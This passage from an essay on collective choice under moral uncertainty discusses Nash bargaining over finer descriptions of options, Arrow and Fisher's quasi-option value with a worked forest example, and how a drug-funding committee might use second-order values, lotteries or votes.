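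In London and Mohseni's model, the parties bargain under Nash's solution, which selects the deal with the highest product of the two sides' gains. They find that the expected benefit of refinement is greatest when the parties' weights are perfectly opposed. If both parties had given the seeds a weight of 0.8, they would have had nothing to trade and would have cut the orange in half. The moral parliament also turns differences in priorities into trades, but its delegates usually need several decisions to trade across, while the parties in this model trade within a single decision.

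London and Mohseni claim that both parties gain in expectation whenever they might turn out to weigh the parts differently. Their proof relies on the premise that, under Nash's solution, neither side loses when more deals become possible, which is not true in general. Suppose the best deal gives each side 7, for a product of 49, and refinement adds a deal worth 10 to one side and 6 to the other. The new deal's product is 60, so Nash's solution selects it and the second side loses 1.

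If each side is equally likely to come out ahead, both still gain on average, because the total has risen from 14 to 16. But a party that expects to end up with 6 has a reason to keep the description coarse, or to agree to refine it only if the other side promises compensation.

London and Mohseni also have a result for *zero-sum* conflicts, in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. Suppose one player splits an act into two finer acts that might not preserve this exact opposition. If both players prefer the same finer act, they can settle on it, and if they prefer different ones, their combined payoff is no worse on average than before. The best stable outcome therefore improves in expectation. They exclude games such as chess, whose rules fix the opposition. In the proof, they also assume that a change that helps one player doesn't tend to hurt the other, which is stronger than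 the condition stated in the theorem. Two groups of patients competing for one budget may not meet this stronger assumption.

The drug committee could try this if its budget pays for both doses and nursing hours. The members who care most about numbers may mainly want doses, while those who put the sickest first may mainly want nurses. A report that gave only each side's overall score for A and B would not show these priorities. To find a trade, the members need to know who values which part of the budget, but they don't need to put the two sides' scores on a common scale.

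### Keeping the choice open

If refinement doesn't help, a committee may be able to postpone the irreversible part of its decision. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed how to value such a delay. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis for environmental policy, explains their model with a forest that a government can preserve or clear for farming. Clearing is irreversible, and the government knows the value of the farmland but not the future value of the forest.

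Suppose clearing the forest now is worth 40 in this period and 60 in the next. Preserving it is worth 30 in this period and either 100 or 10 in the next, with equal probability. The government will know which by the start of the next period.

| Plan | Now | Later, if the forest proves valuable | Later, if it does not | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear it now | 40 | 60 | 60 | 100 |
| Preserve it for good | 30 | 100 | 10 | 85 |
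| Preserve it now and decide later | 30 | 100 (preserve) | 60 (clear) | 110 |

Waiting is worth 10 more than clearing the forest now, and this difference is the *quasi-option value*. An analyst who compared only clearing the forest with preserving it permanently would clear it. The forest's later value could depend on a moral question, such as whether a species matters apart from its use to people, as well as on a scientific one.

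The gain comes entirely from learning. If the government expected to know no more later than it does now, its best plan after waiting would still be to clear the forest, for a total of 90, losing 10 by delaying. The OECD also says that delay gains nothing if the ignorance can't be resolved. A committee whose trade-off has no exact rate therefore shouldn't wait for one to appear. It can still have reason to wait if it expects to learn more about the facts or to find a better version of one of its options.

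The government doesn't need an exact probability to use this model. If *p* is the probability that the forest proves valuable, waiting is worth 90 + 40*p*, which is more than 100 whenever *p* is above 0.25. A range from 0.3 to 0.7 would therefore justify waiting. But the government does need to know which choices it can reverse and what it might learn, and a statement such as "60 per cent confident that clearing is right" includes neither.

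The option's value varies greatly. The OECD describes a study of tropical forests in Costa Rica in which uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than conventional questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. But in a survey of 158 people about cleaning up Clear Lake in Iowa, respondents valued the chance to learn more before committing at more than 75 per cent of what they would pay for the improvement.

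Delay can also be irreversible. A government that puts off spending on climate change keeps its money available but allows warming that it can't undo. Even if the drug committee signs only a one-year contract, patients who go without treatment this year may not be alive next year. Calling one option "reversible" may therefore hide a moral judgement about whose losses count.

### Choosing without an answer

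When the committee has to act and both drugs remain admissible, it can turn to one of Levi's second-order values. Members who will never agree about severity may still agree that the committee should keep its promises or avoid disrupting treatment that has begun. They can apply several such considerations in turn, but the order may matter. If ease of reversal favours A and a promise to last year's patients favours B, the one they apply first decides the choice. The members should settle the order before they work out which drug it favours. Otherwise, each can argue for the order that gives her the result she wanted. They will also need facts that a list of theories and weights leaves out, such as how long the contracts last and who has promised what.

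A lottery requires less agreement, because the members need only accept that both drugs are admissible and decide what chance to give each. Funding A could fall short of the better option by up to 1 unit and funding B by up to 2, but a draw that gives A a two-thirds chance has an expected shortfall of at most 0.67, whatever the weight is. This is an advantage before the draw, but once the committee has funded one drug, the shortfall may still be the full 1 unit for A or 2 for B.

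The stronger reason for a lottery is fairness to the patients, but equal chances are not neutral between the members' views. If the sickest do have a special claim, giving them the same chance as everyone else fails to respect it. A committee could instead set the chances according to its credences, and the chair's 0.7 would be enough for this. But the patients might reasonably ask why their chances should depend on how confident the committee is.

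The committee should also decide which options to include in the draw. If an official lists three versions of A and one of B, and each item has an equal chance, A has a probability of 0.75. Drawing between the two groups of patients avoids this.

A vote suits a lasting disagreement better than it suits shared doubt. It requires knowing who may vote and what each of them chooses, but no weights or credences. Members can accept the result as fair even if they think it is mistaken. A committee that meets regularly could also let members trade votes across decisions, as the delegates in a moral parliament do. If members also disagree about the voting rule, they will have to use one that was in place before the dispute, such as the one in the committee's standing orders.

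A vote is less useful when all the members share the same doubt. If they all think the weight is somewhere between 0.5 and 0.8, and none leans either way, their votes would be arbitrary. A lottery would be just as likely to pick the right option, and the patients would know that the choice had been made by lottery.
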